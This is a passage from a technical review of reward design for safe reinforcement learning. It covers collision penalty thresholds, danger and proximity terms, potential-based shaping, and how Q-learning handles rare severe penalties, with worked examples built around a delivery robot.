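Their algorithm learns a model of how the system moves, simulates 10 steps ahead from states it has already visited, and recalculates C from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. Thomas and colleagues tested it on four simulated bodies (a hopper, a cheetah, an ant and a humanoid), where a violation meant falling over or, for the cheetah, touching the ground with its head. The algorithm earned returns similar to or better than those of methods that learn without a model, with a fraction of the violations. When they set C by hand instead, larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slowed learning of the task.

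The value of ten steps for H in these tasks is a guess, because nobody knows the true value. Looking further ahead is safer in principle, but the model's errors build up with each predicted step.

### Safe value functions and the viability kernel

The bound above depends only on the range of the rewards, so it can be far larger than a particular task needs. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies the threshold penalty and what happens above it. The paper uses the viability kernel from control theory, which is the set of all states from which some way of acting avoids failure for ever. Outside the kernel, failure is inevitable. The robot is inside the kernel as long as it can still stop before the wall.

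Their main theorem covers deterministic systems in which failure comes within at most T steps of leaving the kernel. For these there is always a finite penalty, paid once on failure, above which every optimal policy stays in the kernel. In discrete time it is enough for the penalty to exceed

[R_U(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min] / γ^T

R_U is the highest reward outside the kernel, and R_out is the highest reward for any action that doesn't lead into the kernel. R_in is the lowest reward for an action that stays inside, and V_min is the lowest value of any state in the kernel when the agent acts as well as it safely can. The bracketed term measures how much the agent could gain by leaving, and dividing by γ^T again offsets the discount on a late penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, T = 10 and V_min = 0, the result is about 12.7. Thomas and colleagues' bound gives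 about 11 as a single penalty, and the results differ because steps are counted slightly differently.

Under the theorem, an optimal policy never fails when the penalty is above the threshold, so it never incurs the penalty. Its return is the same however far the penalty exceeds the threshold, and no safe policy can get a higher return. A designer of a deterministic system who doesn't know the threshold can therefore choose a penalty that is certainly above it and lose nothing, provided that the computer finds the exact optimum.

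#### A robot on a shelf

Massiani and colleagues work out one example exactly, using a reward that is badly designed on purpose. A robot drives on a shelf 1 metre long at 0.2 metres per second and loses 1 point per second until it reaches the far end. If it goes over the near edge instead, it gains 1 point per second while it falls, and then it breaks.

A robot standing at the near edge can either drive for five seconds or fall. Without discounting, the drive is worth −5 and a one-second fall +1, so the penalty for breaking has to exceed 6. With discounting at a time scale of one second, where a reward one second away counts for 37% of its value, the paper's formula gives a threshold of about 4.4. With the same discounting, a five-second fall raises the threshold to about 295.

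Making the robot more far-sighted doesn't always lower the threshold. As the time scale increases from a quarter of a second to one and a half seconds, the threshold for the one-second fall drops from 27 to about 4.2, then climbs back towards 6 at longer time scales. A more far-sighted robot gives more weight to the breakage, but also to the whole five seconds of driving that a fall would spare it.

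#### Ordinary rewards can raise the threshold

Another example is a simplified satellite with a small thruster, which fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. The discount factor is 0.6 per one-second step, which is very short-sighted. Massiani and colleagues tried three rewards for the same task of holding a set distance:

- They gave 1 point for being at rest at the right distance and nothing otherwise. Any penalty above zero was enough.
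- They gave 1 point for being near the right distance at any speed. A satellite can pass through that band too fast to recover and still collect points, and the penalty had to reach 111.
- They subtracted points for high speed and for using the thruster. This made some safe recoveries costly, and the penalty had to reach 136.

At a discount factor of 0.6, a penalty of 111 that is nine steps away counts for only about 1.1, slightly more than an immediate reward of 1.

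Designers rarely know the viability kernel exactly, but they can still use the pattern. Adding reward in clearly recoverable states never raises the threshold, and neither does subtracting reward in clearly lost ones. Intermediate rewards meant to speed up learning can raise it if they can also be earned in lost states, as can per-step penalties that reduce the return from staying safe. If a penalty isn't working, it is worth checking for these causes before raising it again.

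The theorem requires a limit on the time to failure, which some smooth models of motion don't have. It also assumes exact values, but a neural network only estimates them. Because the network shares parameters between safe and unsafe states, a huge penalty outside the kernel can distort the estimates inside it. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty is enough for a policy learned with a neural network.

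### When actions have uncertain results

In the delivery robot's yard, the same action ends well 999 times in 1,000. Every action there can end safely or unsafely, so designers have to compare probabilities.

Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension of their bound to this case. Call an action low-risk if some way of continuing keeps the total probability of a violation below p, and high-risk otherwise. Suppose that a high-risk action causes a violation within H steps with a probability of at least q. The argument from before then leads to the condition

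C(qγ^H − p) > r_max(1 − qγ^H) − (1 − p)r_min

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty C must be about 4.8 if the chance of failure within 10 steps is below 1% for low-risk actions and at least 20% for high-risk ones. When failure is certain, the corresponding value is 0.11. This works because the gap between 1% and 20% is wide.

The sketch has no such gap because it divides all actions at a single level p. Thomas and colleagues note that q then can't exceed p. That makes the bracket on the left negative, so with rewards between 0 and 1, no positive C meets the condition, and the formula they derive from it fails.

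When future harm is discounted, even a large penalty can leave an agent preferring the more dangerous action, because postponing an accident reduces its discounted harm. Suppose one action has a 4.9% chance of an immediate crash and another has a 5.1% chance of a crash 10 steps later. At γ = 0.99, the later crash counts for 90% as much as an immediate one, so the discounted risks are 4.9% and 4.6%. The agent therefore prefers the second action, although it is more likely to cause a crash, and raising the penalty strengthens that preference.

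### The Minmax penalty

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using no discount. It considers tasks that end in either a safe or an unsafe final state. A policy counts as safe if it minimizes the probability of an unsafe ending from every starting state. The paper seeks a penalty, called the Minmax penalty, that makes every optimal policy safe in this sense, whatever the task's other rewards are. It builds this penalty from two properties of the environment.

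- The diameter, D, is the longest expected time to an ending. To find it, one takes the maximum over all starting states and all policies that are sure to end eventually.
- The controllability, written κ here, measures how much the choice of policy changes the chance of a safe ending. For two policies, one finds the starting state where their chances differ most and notes the difference. κ is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies.

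The reward for an unsafe ending must then be below both r_min and (r_min − r_max) × D/κ. The reasoning is similar to calculating an indifference point. Over D steps, a reckless policy can earn at most (r_max − r_min) × D more than a careful one. The careful policy's probability of avoiding the unsafe ending is at least κ higher, so the penalty times κ must exceed this extra reward.

If two different policies are equally safe, such as two clear routes around the same obstacle, their difference in risk is zero. Under the literal definition, κ is then also zero, and the formula divides by zero. The proof only compares a policy with a safer one, so the minimum should be taken only over pairs of policies that differ in risk. The figures below use that interpretation.

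#### The chain walk

Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate the penalty with a world of four states. From the start, one action leads to an unsafe ending in one step. The other leads to the goal in two steps, through a middle state. Each step subtracts 1 point.

If the step into the unsafe state also has a reward of −1, the agent scores −1 by entering that state and −2 by reaching the goal, so it always enters the unsafe state. Once the reward for entering the unsafe state is below −2, the agent walks to the goal instead. The formula gives the same threshold. With D = 2, κ = 1 and rewards between −1 and 0, the bound is −1 × 2/1 = −2.

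If each action goes wrong with probability 0.25, the first move leads to the other state one time in four, and the agent stays in the middle state one time in four. D is still 2, but κ falls to 0.5, because the careful policy ends safely 75% of the time and the careless one 25%. The bound becomes −4.

#### How tight the bound is

By the 2023 theorem, the optimal policy is safe for all task rewards if the reward for every unsafe ending is below the bound, and unsafe for all task rewards if that reward is above it. This would make the bound exact.

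The second part is too strong. Suppose an agent can leave a room by a safe exit or an unsafe one, each one step away, with rewards between −1 and 0. D and κ are both 1, so the bound is −1. If the safe exit gives a reward of 0 and the unsafe one −0.9, the unsafe reward is above the bound, but the optimal policy still uses the safe exit. A weaker claim does hold in this room, which is that the milder penalty fails to prevent the unsafe choice in some task. If the safe exit gave −1, the agent would choose the unsafe one.

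The noisy chain walk is also a counterexample. Solving it directly shows that the agent heads for the goal once the unsafe reward is below about −2.33, a much smaller penalty than −4.

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love et al., 2024), a later version presented as a workshop poster, no longer treats the formula as exact. It defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that makes optimal policies safe regardless of the task, and uses D and κ to bound it from below and above. It also states that estimating this penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in large environments.

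The delivery robot shows how loose the formula can be. Its rewards per minute lie between −1 and 99, the longest trip takes 30 minutes, and the policies that differ in risk differ by 0.001. The formula therefore gives a penalty of 100 × 30/0.001, or 3 million, while the real task needs only 19,900. The formula's penalty is larger partly because it has to cover every possible task, including one where each minute in the yard earns 99 points. But about 1 million would be enough even for the least favourable task on this site.

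### When every policy carries some risk

In a deterministic system, a penalty above the threshold does not reduce the optimal policy's return, because that policy never incurs it. When every choice carries some risk, every policy incurs the penalty in expectation, and increasing it keeps changing which policy is optimal.

Suppose the long route is also slightly dangerous, with a collision on 1 trip in 10,000, and that a forklift hits the parked robot on 1 occasion in 20,000. The best choice then depends on the penalty C as follows:

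| Penalty C | Best choice | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 22,100 | Short route | 1 in 1,000 |
| From about 22,100 to 1.4 million | Long route | 1 in 10,000 |
| Above about 1.4 million | Stay parked | 1 in 20,000 |

When the penalty is above 1.4 million, the robot gives up every delivery to lower the risk of harm by 1 in 20,000. Raising the penalty further has no effect, because the policy already has the lowest possible probability of harm. The robot is in effect following the lexicographic rule, under which minimizing the probability of harm takes priority over everything else.

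Nangue Tasse and colleagues define a safe policy as one that minimises the probability of harm, so their penalty has to put the robot in the bottom row. Their formula gives a penalty of 60 million for the new figures. They acknowledge that the method leads to very risk-averse policies and cannot treat a broken vase as less serious than an injured baby. Massiani and colleagues expect penalising failure to harm task performance when nothing can rule out failure, and suggest limiting the risk to a stated level instead.

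Setting the penalty large enough to avoid harm wherever possible makes sense only if some policy can avoid harm. If none can, the designers have to decide how much risk to accept, and deriving the penalty from that level of risk is the better starting point.

### Learning the penalty during training

D and κ depend on every policy in the environment, so nobody can calculate them for a realistic robot. Nangue Tasse and colleagues instead have the agent track the lowest and highest state values it estimates while learning. Whenever the agent reaches an unsafe state, its reward is the lowest value minus the highest, so the designers don't have to choose a penalty themselves.

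They tested this on a small grid with a goal, a wall and a patch of lava. The agent earns 1 point at the goal and loses 0.1 per step, and a random action replaces its chosen action on a quarter of its moves. With fixed penalties from 0 to 5, the agent learned policies that ended in the lava when the penalty was small, and took longer to learn when it was large. The penalty that the agent set for itself balanced failure rate and learning time well. When random moves became more frequent, the agent arrived at a larger penalty and took longer, safer paths, but it still fell into the lava more often because it starts next to the lava.

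They also used Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, and made one task harder by ending the run at any collision. An ordinary learning algorithm learned quick, risky routes with a fairly high collision rate, and so did two methods that limit a separate cost, even with that limit set to zero. Adding the learned penalty to the ordinary algorithm made its failure rate much lower. It also earned less reward, partly because reward is given for moving straight towards the goal.

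Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues present the shortcut as a standalone method in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (2026). The penalty is again the gap between the lowest and highest estimated state values. The method works with any base algorithm and adds no settings to tune.

The shortcut leaves out the division by κ. This doesn't matter when an unsafe choice nearly always ends badly, such as when an agent steers into a pillar. When harm is rare, the omission makes the penalty far too small. The delivery robot's highest state value is 99, one minute before a delivery on the long route, and its lowest is about 0. With accurate estimates, its learned penalty would be about 100 points. At that penalty, the short route is still worth 89.8, against 70 for the long route, so the robot crosses the yard on every trip. The penalty would have to be about 200 times larger to make the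 robot take the long route.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue that the penalty corrects itself in random environments, because each accident lowers the value estimates and widens the gap. This correction may be enough when a quarter of all moves go wrong, but an accident on 1 trip in 1,000 barely affects the averages.

### What oversized penalties do in training

Experiments on deterministic systems show that very large penalties have a drawback, even though the theorem implies that larger penalties are harmless in these systems.

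Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, with a low and a high penalty for violations. The two tasks were steering a simple wheeled vehicle along a winding path inside a lane and flying a four-rotor drone round a vertical loop under a ceiling. In both, the target path deliberately leaves the permitted area, so following it exactly would break the rules. For comparison, they also tested their own method, which uses a filter that allows an action only if a safe recovery remains possible. They trained each version 10 times and tested each trained policy on 1,000 runs.

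| Task | Method | Runs without a violation | Typical distance from target path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m |
| Vehicle | High penalty | 100% | 1.11 m |
| Vehicle | Safety filter | 100% | 0.53 m |
| Drone | Low penalty | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Drone | High penalty | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Drone | Safety filter | 100% | 0.59 m |

For the vehicle, the high penalty removed the violations but doubled the distance from the path. The filtered policy was just as safe, stayed as close to the path as the reckless one, and beat the high-penalty policy on speed and heading. A better safe policy therefore existed, but the learner didn't find it, even though by Massiani and colleagues' theorem a large penalty shouldn't have made that policy any less attractive.

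The low penalty didn't improve performance much on the drone task either. The typical error was only 14 centimetres smaller than with the high penalty, well within the variation between training runs, and the drone flew above the ceiling in more than half of its flights. With the high penalty, the few violations were at most 4 millimetres above the ceiling. On both tasks, the high penalty also kept far more runs free of violations than two methods that adjust the weight on safety during training. Setting the penalty too high seems to be a much smaller mistake on these tasks than setting it too low.

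Several things could explain why the learner misses the better policy. Massiani and colleagues mention poor exploration, since an agent that meets a huge penalty near the edge of the safe region may stop going there and never learn how close it can safely get. They also mention ill-conditioning, where numbers of very different sizes make a problem hard to solve accurately. A value estimate that must represent a penalty in the thousands can easily lose a difference of a point or two between two safe paths. Random actions during training probably also contribute, because they make positions near the edge more dangerous for the learner than for the finished policy.

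For these reasons, Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, even though theory allows any larger one. Designers seldom know this threshold, but they can lower it by shortening the delay between the mistake and the penalty. Where one lost state leads to another, Massiani and colleagues advise penalising the first. If designers know the last point at which the robot could have stopped, they can penalise it when it passes that point instead of when it reaches the wall four seconds later. H then falls from 40 steps to 1, and the C it needs falls from 0.49 to 0.01.

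## Penalising danger before harm occurs

A collision penalty, whatever its size, applies only when a collision occurs. If the delivery robot passes 5 centimetres behind someone's heels, the trip earns the same reward as one that keeps 3 metres from everybody. In their 2024 review of driving rewards, Abouelazm and colleagues note that such rewards give the same value to near-collisions as to safer driving. The learner also gets little information about the danger in the yard, because 999 trips in 1,000 involve no collision and therefore no penalty.

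Designers can instead subtract points for danger itself. In the earlier breakdown of the robot's risk, someone steps into its path on 1 trip in 100, and the brakes act too late in 1 in 10 of these encounters. With C at 19,900, the expected harm of an encounter is 1,990 points. If the designers subtract 1,990 for each encounter and nothing for collisions, the short route still has an expected return of 70, but the learner receives a penalty ten times as often.

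The encounter penalty only works while the one-in-ten estimate is right. If better brakes stop the robot in 99 of 100 encounters, the short route is worth 88 points, but it still scores about 70.

### Measures of danger

The simplest measure of danger is the distance to the nearest person or object. Time to collision divides this distance by the speed at which it is shrinking. A robot moving at 2 metres per second towards someone standing 10 metres away has a time to collision of 5 seconds. The penalty is usually zero when the time to collision is above a chosen threshold. Below the threshold, it is either a constant or the inverse of the time, in which case the penalty at 1 second is four times the penalty at 4 seconds.

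The review prefers time to collision to distance, because a small gap isn't always critical, while a short time to collision requires an immediate response. But a robot following half a metre behind a walker at the same speed has an infinite time to collision, even though it will hit the walker if he stops. *LA-RL* (2025), a method for highway driving, and *How to Brake?* (2025), a study of emergency braking, combine the two measures. *How to Brake?* also subtracts a penalty proportional to the relative speed in a collision, so its reward covers danger, impact and severity.

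A reward can also penalise danger by multiplying instead of subtracting. *Beyond Policy Support* uses six factors to scale down the reward for progress, and the one based on time to collision can't fall below 0.1. Dangerous driving therefore receives less reward per metre, but these factors alone never make moving forward worse than standing still. The reward also subtracts separate penalties for near-critical situations.

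### A risk-aware driving reward

The review's three authors later built a more elaborate danger term with three colleagues. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, trained simulated cars to cross junctions without traffic lights. The danger term uses the positions, sizes, speeds and accelerations of the car and its neighbours. For vehicles in line with each other and for fixed obstacles, it has the form

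penalty = [(gₓ / rₓ)^pₓ + (g_y / r_y)^p_y + 1]^(−4)

Here gₓ and g_y are the lengthwise and sideways gaps between the two bodies, and rₓ and r_y are the desired clearances. The exponents pₓ and p_y are 2 or 4, depending on which direction matters more. The formula works as intended only if an overlap counts as a gap of zero. The penalty is then 1 at contact and falls towards 0 beyond the desired clearance.

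The reward averages two versions of this penalty. The first uses fixed clearances of 2 metres lengthwise and 0.5 metres sideways. The second uses a stopping distance for the worst case, in which the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can while the learner's car accelerates for 0.3 seconds and then brakes gently. If both are moving at 4 metres per second, this clearance is about 4.7 metres.

When the learner's car is directly behind the other car, the average penalty is about 0.40 at a gap of 2.3 metres and about 0.89 at 1 metre. The reward for progress at that speed is 0.67 per step. If danger and progress have equal weight, as their places in the paper's hierarchy imply, the reward outweighs the penalty at 2.3 metres but not at 1 metre.

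For vehicles on crossing paths, the second version bases the penalty on time to collision, using a logarithmic scale. It is 0 at 7 seconds or more, 0.3 at 3.5 seconds, and 1 at 0.7 seconds or less. Only the most dangerous neighbour counts at each step. Smaller terms cover speed, lane position and comfort, and breaking a traffic rule subtracts 1.

The rewards at the end of a trip are much larger. Arriving earns 50 points, or 25 if the car is too far to one side. Leaving the road subtracts 50, and a collision subtracts between 25 and 50 depending on speed.

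Abouelazm and colleagues compared the full reward with two reduced versions of it by training one car on each for the same number of steps. They then tested the cars on junctions that were not used in training.

| Traffic density | Reward | Arrived | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rules and progress | 34.2% | 42.5% | 23.2% |
| 0.5 | Plus driving style and comfort | 64.0% | 35.5% | 0.2% |
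| 0.5 | Plus danger | 73.1% | 19.6% | 7.3% |
| 1.0 | Rules and progress | 21.2% | 61.9% | 16.7% |
| 1.0 | Plus driving style and comfort | 36.3% | 62.7% | 0.0% |
| 1.0 | Plus danger | 48.4% | 38.8% | 12.8% |

The paper reports that collisions fell by 21% on average. This matches the average drop from the middle version in percentage points, including a third traffic density, whereas the relative drop is about 42%. In the densest traffic, the danger term cut collisions by 24 percentage points but raised departures from the road by 13, which the paper describes as a necessary trade-off.

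The comparison supports adding a danger term to this reward. It can't show whether the elaborate formula works better than a plain time-to-collision penalty, because neither baseline has a danger term.

The final collision rates are still very high, and the end rewards may be part of the reason. Running out of time scores 0, so counting only the end rewards, trying for a well-centred arrival worth 50 points scores at least as well on average as running out of time, even with a 50% chance of a collision. The reward is also meant to stop cars from hitting an obstacle to escape the penalties for waiting, but its speed term still subtracts 0.125 for every stationary step. Without discounting, 200 stationary steps lose as many points as a very slow collision.

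### Penalties from verified violation rates

A danger term can also measure the policy's own tendency to make mistakes. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) uses rules for a small wheeled robot, such as "if an obstacle is close in front, do not go forward". Each rule covers a region of possible sensor readings. The violation rate is the share of that region in which the policy would choose the forbidden action.

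Formal verification, which proves statements about a network's output over a whole region of inputs, can calculate this share, but it took about 2 minutes 37 seconds, far too long to repeat throughout training. Marchesini and colleagues instead estimated the share from 100 points sampled in the region. This took 0.05 seconds and gave an average of 76.0%, compared with the verified 76.5%. When the robot enters a region covered by a rule, they subtract the estimated share from its reward. After a collision that no rule covered, the program creates a new rule from the robot's state and action.

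In an unfamiliar test arena, where the robot could pass through obstacles at a cost, the results were as follows:

| Training method | Average goals reached | Average collision cost |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| Flat collision penalty | 6.4 | 25.5 |
| Violation-rate penalty | 7.7 | 17.9 |
| Separate limit on collisions | 2.5 | 18.2 |

Marchesini and colleagues then ran the full verification on the trained policies. Violations of the three main rules were about 8% lower than with the flat penalty when obstacles were fixed, and 30% lower when they moved. The policies still broke the rules in part of each region, so the verification measured the remaining violations but did not certify the robot as safe.

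The method needs people to write sensible rules, which is harder for camera images than for 11 distance readings. Its penalty also changes as the policy changes, so the same state and action can receive a penalty of 0.8 early in training and 0.1 later. Results that assume a fixed reward, including the Bellman equation, don't directly apply.

### How danger terms go wrong

#### Counting the same harm twice

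If the robot's designers add the encounter penalty of 1,990 and keep C at 19,900, they subtract the expected harm of a collision twice. The short route's expected return falls from 70 to 50.1. The robot behaves as if C were 39,800, so it accepts half the collision risk that the designers chose. Abouelazm and colleagues avoided a similar overlap. They accept that risky driving makes passengers uncomfortable, but they left following distance out of their comfort term because their danger term already covered it.

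#### Collecting safety rewards without doing the task

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists, among the rewards in use, a small bonus for every step without a collision. If the delivery robot received 2 points for each minute without a collision, it would gain 1 point a minute after its travel penalty, and over a long enough period it would earn more by driving around than by delivering. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards written by language models, warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer runs for this reason.

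Bonuses for improvement have a related loophole. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, which cover reward shaping, Klassen (2016) cites a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but didn't penalise it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. A robot that earns points for moving away from people could likewise collect them by repeatedly approaching and retreating.

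#### Looking safe

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested a one-sided bonus on two small grid tasks, one of which required finding the only gap in a strip of lava. The agent earned the bonus whenever it moved closer to the goal and lost nothing when it moved back. None of the 20 runs learned either task, and the finished policies went round in loops. On the lava task, 7.7% of early training episodes with the bonus ended in the lava, compared with 22.5% without it, so someone who looked only at deaths would have picked the agent that never learned the task.

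A proximity penalty can make behaviour more dangerous. If a robot loses points for each second it spends near people, it can halve the loss by passing them at twice the speed, which would make any collision worse.

### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping means adding rewards to guide learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of it that cannot create these loopholes in the optimal policy. The designers give every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and add

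F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′. Over three steps, the discounted sum of these additions is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle of the sum appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If all final states have a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) is left. This is the same for every policy that starts in s₀, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Shaping also subtracts Φ(s) from the Q-value of every action available in state s, so the best action doesn't change.

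Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that single steps around a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its return by looping. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the optimal policy in some environments, unless the designers know more about the environment.

#### A three-state example

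A plain proximity penalty does not have this form. Suppose there are three states: the depot, the yard and the end of the trip. With C at 9,900 and no discounting, the short route through the yard has an expected return of 80: −5 for reaching the yard and an average of 85 for the rest. The long route goes straight from the depot to the end and earns 70.

| Added reward | Entering the yard | Leaving the yard | Short route | Long route |
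|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 80 | 70 |
| Proximity penalty of 15 | −15 | 0 | 65 | 70 |
| Potential of −15 in the yard, 0 elsewhere | −15 | +15 | 80 | 70 |

The proximity penalty makes the robot go round the yard. The potential also penalises entry but cancels that penalty on exit, so the short route remains optimal. Because the penalty is cancelled, the robot can't gain reward by moving in loops, but the method also can't make an optimal robot more cautious.

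#### What happens during learning

Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping produces the same learning updates as initialising the Q-values to Φ. A low potential in the yard is therefore like an initial belief that the yard is bad, which experience can correct. Bahrpeyma cautions that this equivalence holds for Q-learning with a table and doesn't automatically extend to neural networks.

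The guarantee covers the optimal policy but not the number of accidents that happen while learning it. The refund also applies when a run ends in harm, because every final state has a potential of 0. In the three-state example, the robot gets its 15 points back whether it leaves the yard by making a delivery or by colliding. Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured the effect in their lava task, with 10 runs for each reward. They gave states closer to the goal less negative potentials.

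| Potential | Early episodes ending in lava | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 76% |
| Straight-line distance to the goal | 53.3% | 61% |
| Straight-line distance, lower next to lava | 56.3% | 64% |
| Shortest walkable path to the goal | 28.9% | 93% |

Halfway to the goal, shaping based on straight-line distance gave a reward of about 0.5 for stepping into the lava and about 0.12 for the best step forward. An agent that had not yet learned to value the goal therefore received more reward for dying than for moving forward. Lowering the potential next to the lava made no measurable difference to learning. Giving the lava itself a low potential would remove the reward for stepping into it, but would also amount to an ordinary penalty for dying.

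Learning was fastest with the shortest-path potential because it pointed to the gap in the lava, but early deaths were somewhat more common than without shaping. In *RECREG* (2026), which trains agents under formally stated safety rules, one version of potential-based shaping destabilised learning so badly that the agent settled on the safest policy and earned no task reward. Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that the benefit of shaping depends on the initial Q-values and the task's own rewards, and that adding a constant to the potential can increase that benefit.

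### Whether danger belongs in the goal

Some designers see danger terms as a learning aid. If C already reflects the harm of a collision, a near miss is useful evidence about the policy but causes no further loss. On this view, designers should make a danger term potential-based or remove it before training ends. Knox and colleagues similarly count unsafe shaping as a flaw, and they found it in 13 of 19 papers.

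The opposing view is that the original reward was incomplete. *medR* (2026), on rewards for clinical treatment, notes that leaving the optimal policy unchanged is the right aim only if the base reward already defines ideal behaviour. Its own base reward is mortality, which does not distinguish between two patients who both survive, even though their treatment can have been very different. Similarly, a person who jumps out of the robot's way has been frightened and may stop using the yard. Many people would also object to a robot that exposed them to danger without their noticing.

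To separate the two, designers can ask whether they would still want the robot to keep its distance even if they knew no collision would follow. Suppose they would, and they set a penalty of 50 points for the fright a near miss causes. Near misses happen on 9 trips in 1,000, so this penalty lowers the expected reward by 0.45 points a trip. Designers can add it to the full collision penalty without double counting, because it covers a different harm. The encounter penalty of 1,990 only stands in for collisions, so keeping it in the reward alongside C would count them twice.

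The distinction is harder to apply when nobody trusts the collision estimate. A permanent danger term then provides a margin against errors in C or the simulator. Removing it on the grounds that C covers everything would be overconfident. Designers still have to decide how large the margin should be. Some prefer to set a separate limit on exposure to danger, which avoids having to choose a penalty for each near miss.

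## What Q-learning does with rare, severe penalties

A penalty affects a learned policy only through the estimates the algorithm makes from experience. If the robot never collides during training, it never receives the penalty C, and it learns the same policy whether C is 100 or 9 million. Q-learning is a good algorithm for studying this problem because its mathematics is well understood and many newer methods build on it.

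### The update and its convergence theorem

In its basic form, Q-learning keeps a table with one estimate, Q(s, a), for each action in each state. After the learner takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the program changes that one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), is a one-sample version of the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, which averages over all possible next states. The step size, α, sets how far the estimate moves towards the target. With α = 0.1, it moves a tenth of the way.

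Christopher Watkins introduced the method in 1989, and in 1992 he and Peter Dayan proved that the table converges to the optimal Q-values with probability 1. Their theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and γ below 1, under two conditions:

- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The step sizes for each entry add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number. A step size of 1/n on the nth visit meets this condition. A constant step size doesn't, because its squares also add up to infinity.

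Because the steps add up to infinity, an estimate can recover from any starting error. Because their squares don't, the random fluctuations die out.

The theorem doesn't give the number of trips needed for good estimates or limit the number of accidents during learning. It requires the robot to try every action infinitely often, including crossing the yard. A robot that stays out of the yard from the start doesn't meet this condition, yet methods that avoid unsafe exploration aim for exactly that behavior. The proof also applies only when the values are stored in a table. In a neural network, an update for one state also changes the estimates for others, and the values can oscillate or diverge.

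### Sampling error for a rare collision

Suppose the designers set C at 30,000. The true value of the short route is then 59.9 points and that of the long route is 70, so the robot should go round the yard. For simplicity, each trip counts as a single step, so the target is 90 after a safe crossing and −30,010 after a collision.

The probability of 500 crossings without a collision is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%, so after 500 crossings about six in ten learners will assign the short route a value of 90 and prefer it. Theoretical thresholds for the penalty don't prevent this because they assume exact values.

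When a collision does happen, a constant step size makes the estimate fall too far. With α = 0.1, one collision drops it from 90 to −2,920. Each later safe crossing closes a tenth of the gap to 90, so after 48 of them the estimate is above 70 again and the robot goes back to the yard.

How long this takes depends on how often the robot explores. Suppose it picks one of its three options at random on 10% of trips and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate. While it prefers the long route, it crosses the yard on 1 trip in 30, so 48 crossings take about 1,440 trips. It then prefers the short route for about 1,070 trips, until the next collision, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

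Treating the trip as ten separate minutes adds a delay, because a collision first lowers the estimate only for the last minute of the route. With α = 0.1, a tenth of the change passes back by one minute on each later crossing, and the robot makes 38 more crossings before its estimate at the depot falls below 70.

A step size of 1/n avoids the overreaction because it makes the estimate a plain average of the returns, but that average converges slowly. The short route's returns have a standard deviation of about 951 points, while the two routes' average returns differ by only 10.1 points. The robot needs about 35,000 crossings for that difference to equal two standard errors. At 20 crossings a day, that takes nearly five years and involves about 35 collisions.

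Raising C reduces the number of crossings needed, because the difference between the routes grows faster than the noise. With C at 100,000, the same comparison takes about 6,200 crossings. The number never falls below about 4,000, because the learner still has to encounter a few collisions.

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) states that estimating a failure probability p with a relative error of e takes more than (1 − p)/(pe²) independent trials. Measuring the robot's collision rate to within 10% would therefore take about 100,000 crossings. For some safety-critical systems, with failure probabilities around 1 in a billion, the same precision would take 10¹¹ trials.

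### The upward bias of the maximum

The Q-learning target uses the highest of several estimates. When the estimates are noisy, this maximum is too high on average, because it favours actions that happen to have turned out well so far.

This bias is especially harmful when accidents are rare. Suppose the yard has ten possible crossings, each with the same 1 in 1,000 risk and a true value of 59.9. After 500 trips on each, there is a 99.99% chance that at least one has had no collision. The robot rates that crossing at 90 and prefers it to the long route. Q-learning then passes the inflated value back to every state that leads to the yard.

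Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt proposed in 2010, trains two tables on separate experience. It uses one table to pick the best action in the next state and the other to estimate that action's value. A crossing that was lucky in one table's experience is no more likely to have been lucky in the other's, so the value is no longer too high on average.

Most individual estimates can still be wrong even when their average is right. If each table has 250 trips on each crossing, there is a 78% chance that the second table also has no collision on the chosen crossing, in which case it also gives 90. Double Q-learning removes the bias that comes from picking the luckiest option, but it can't account for collisions that neither table has recorded.

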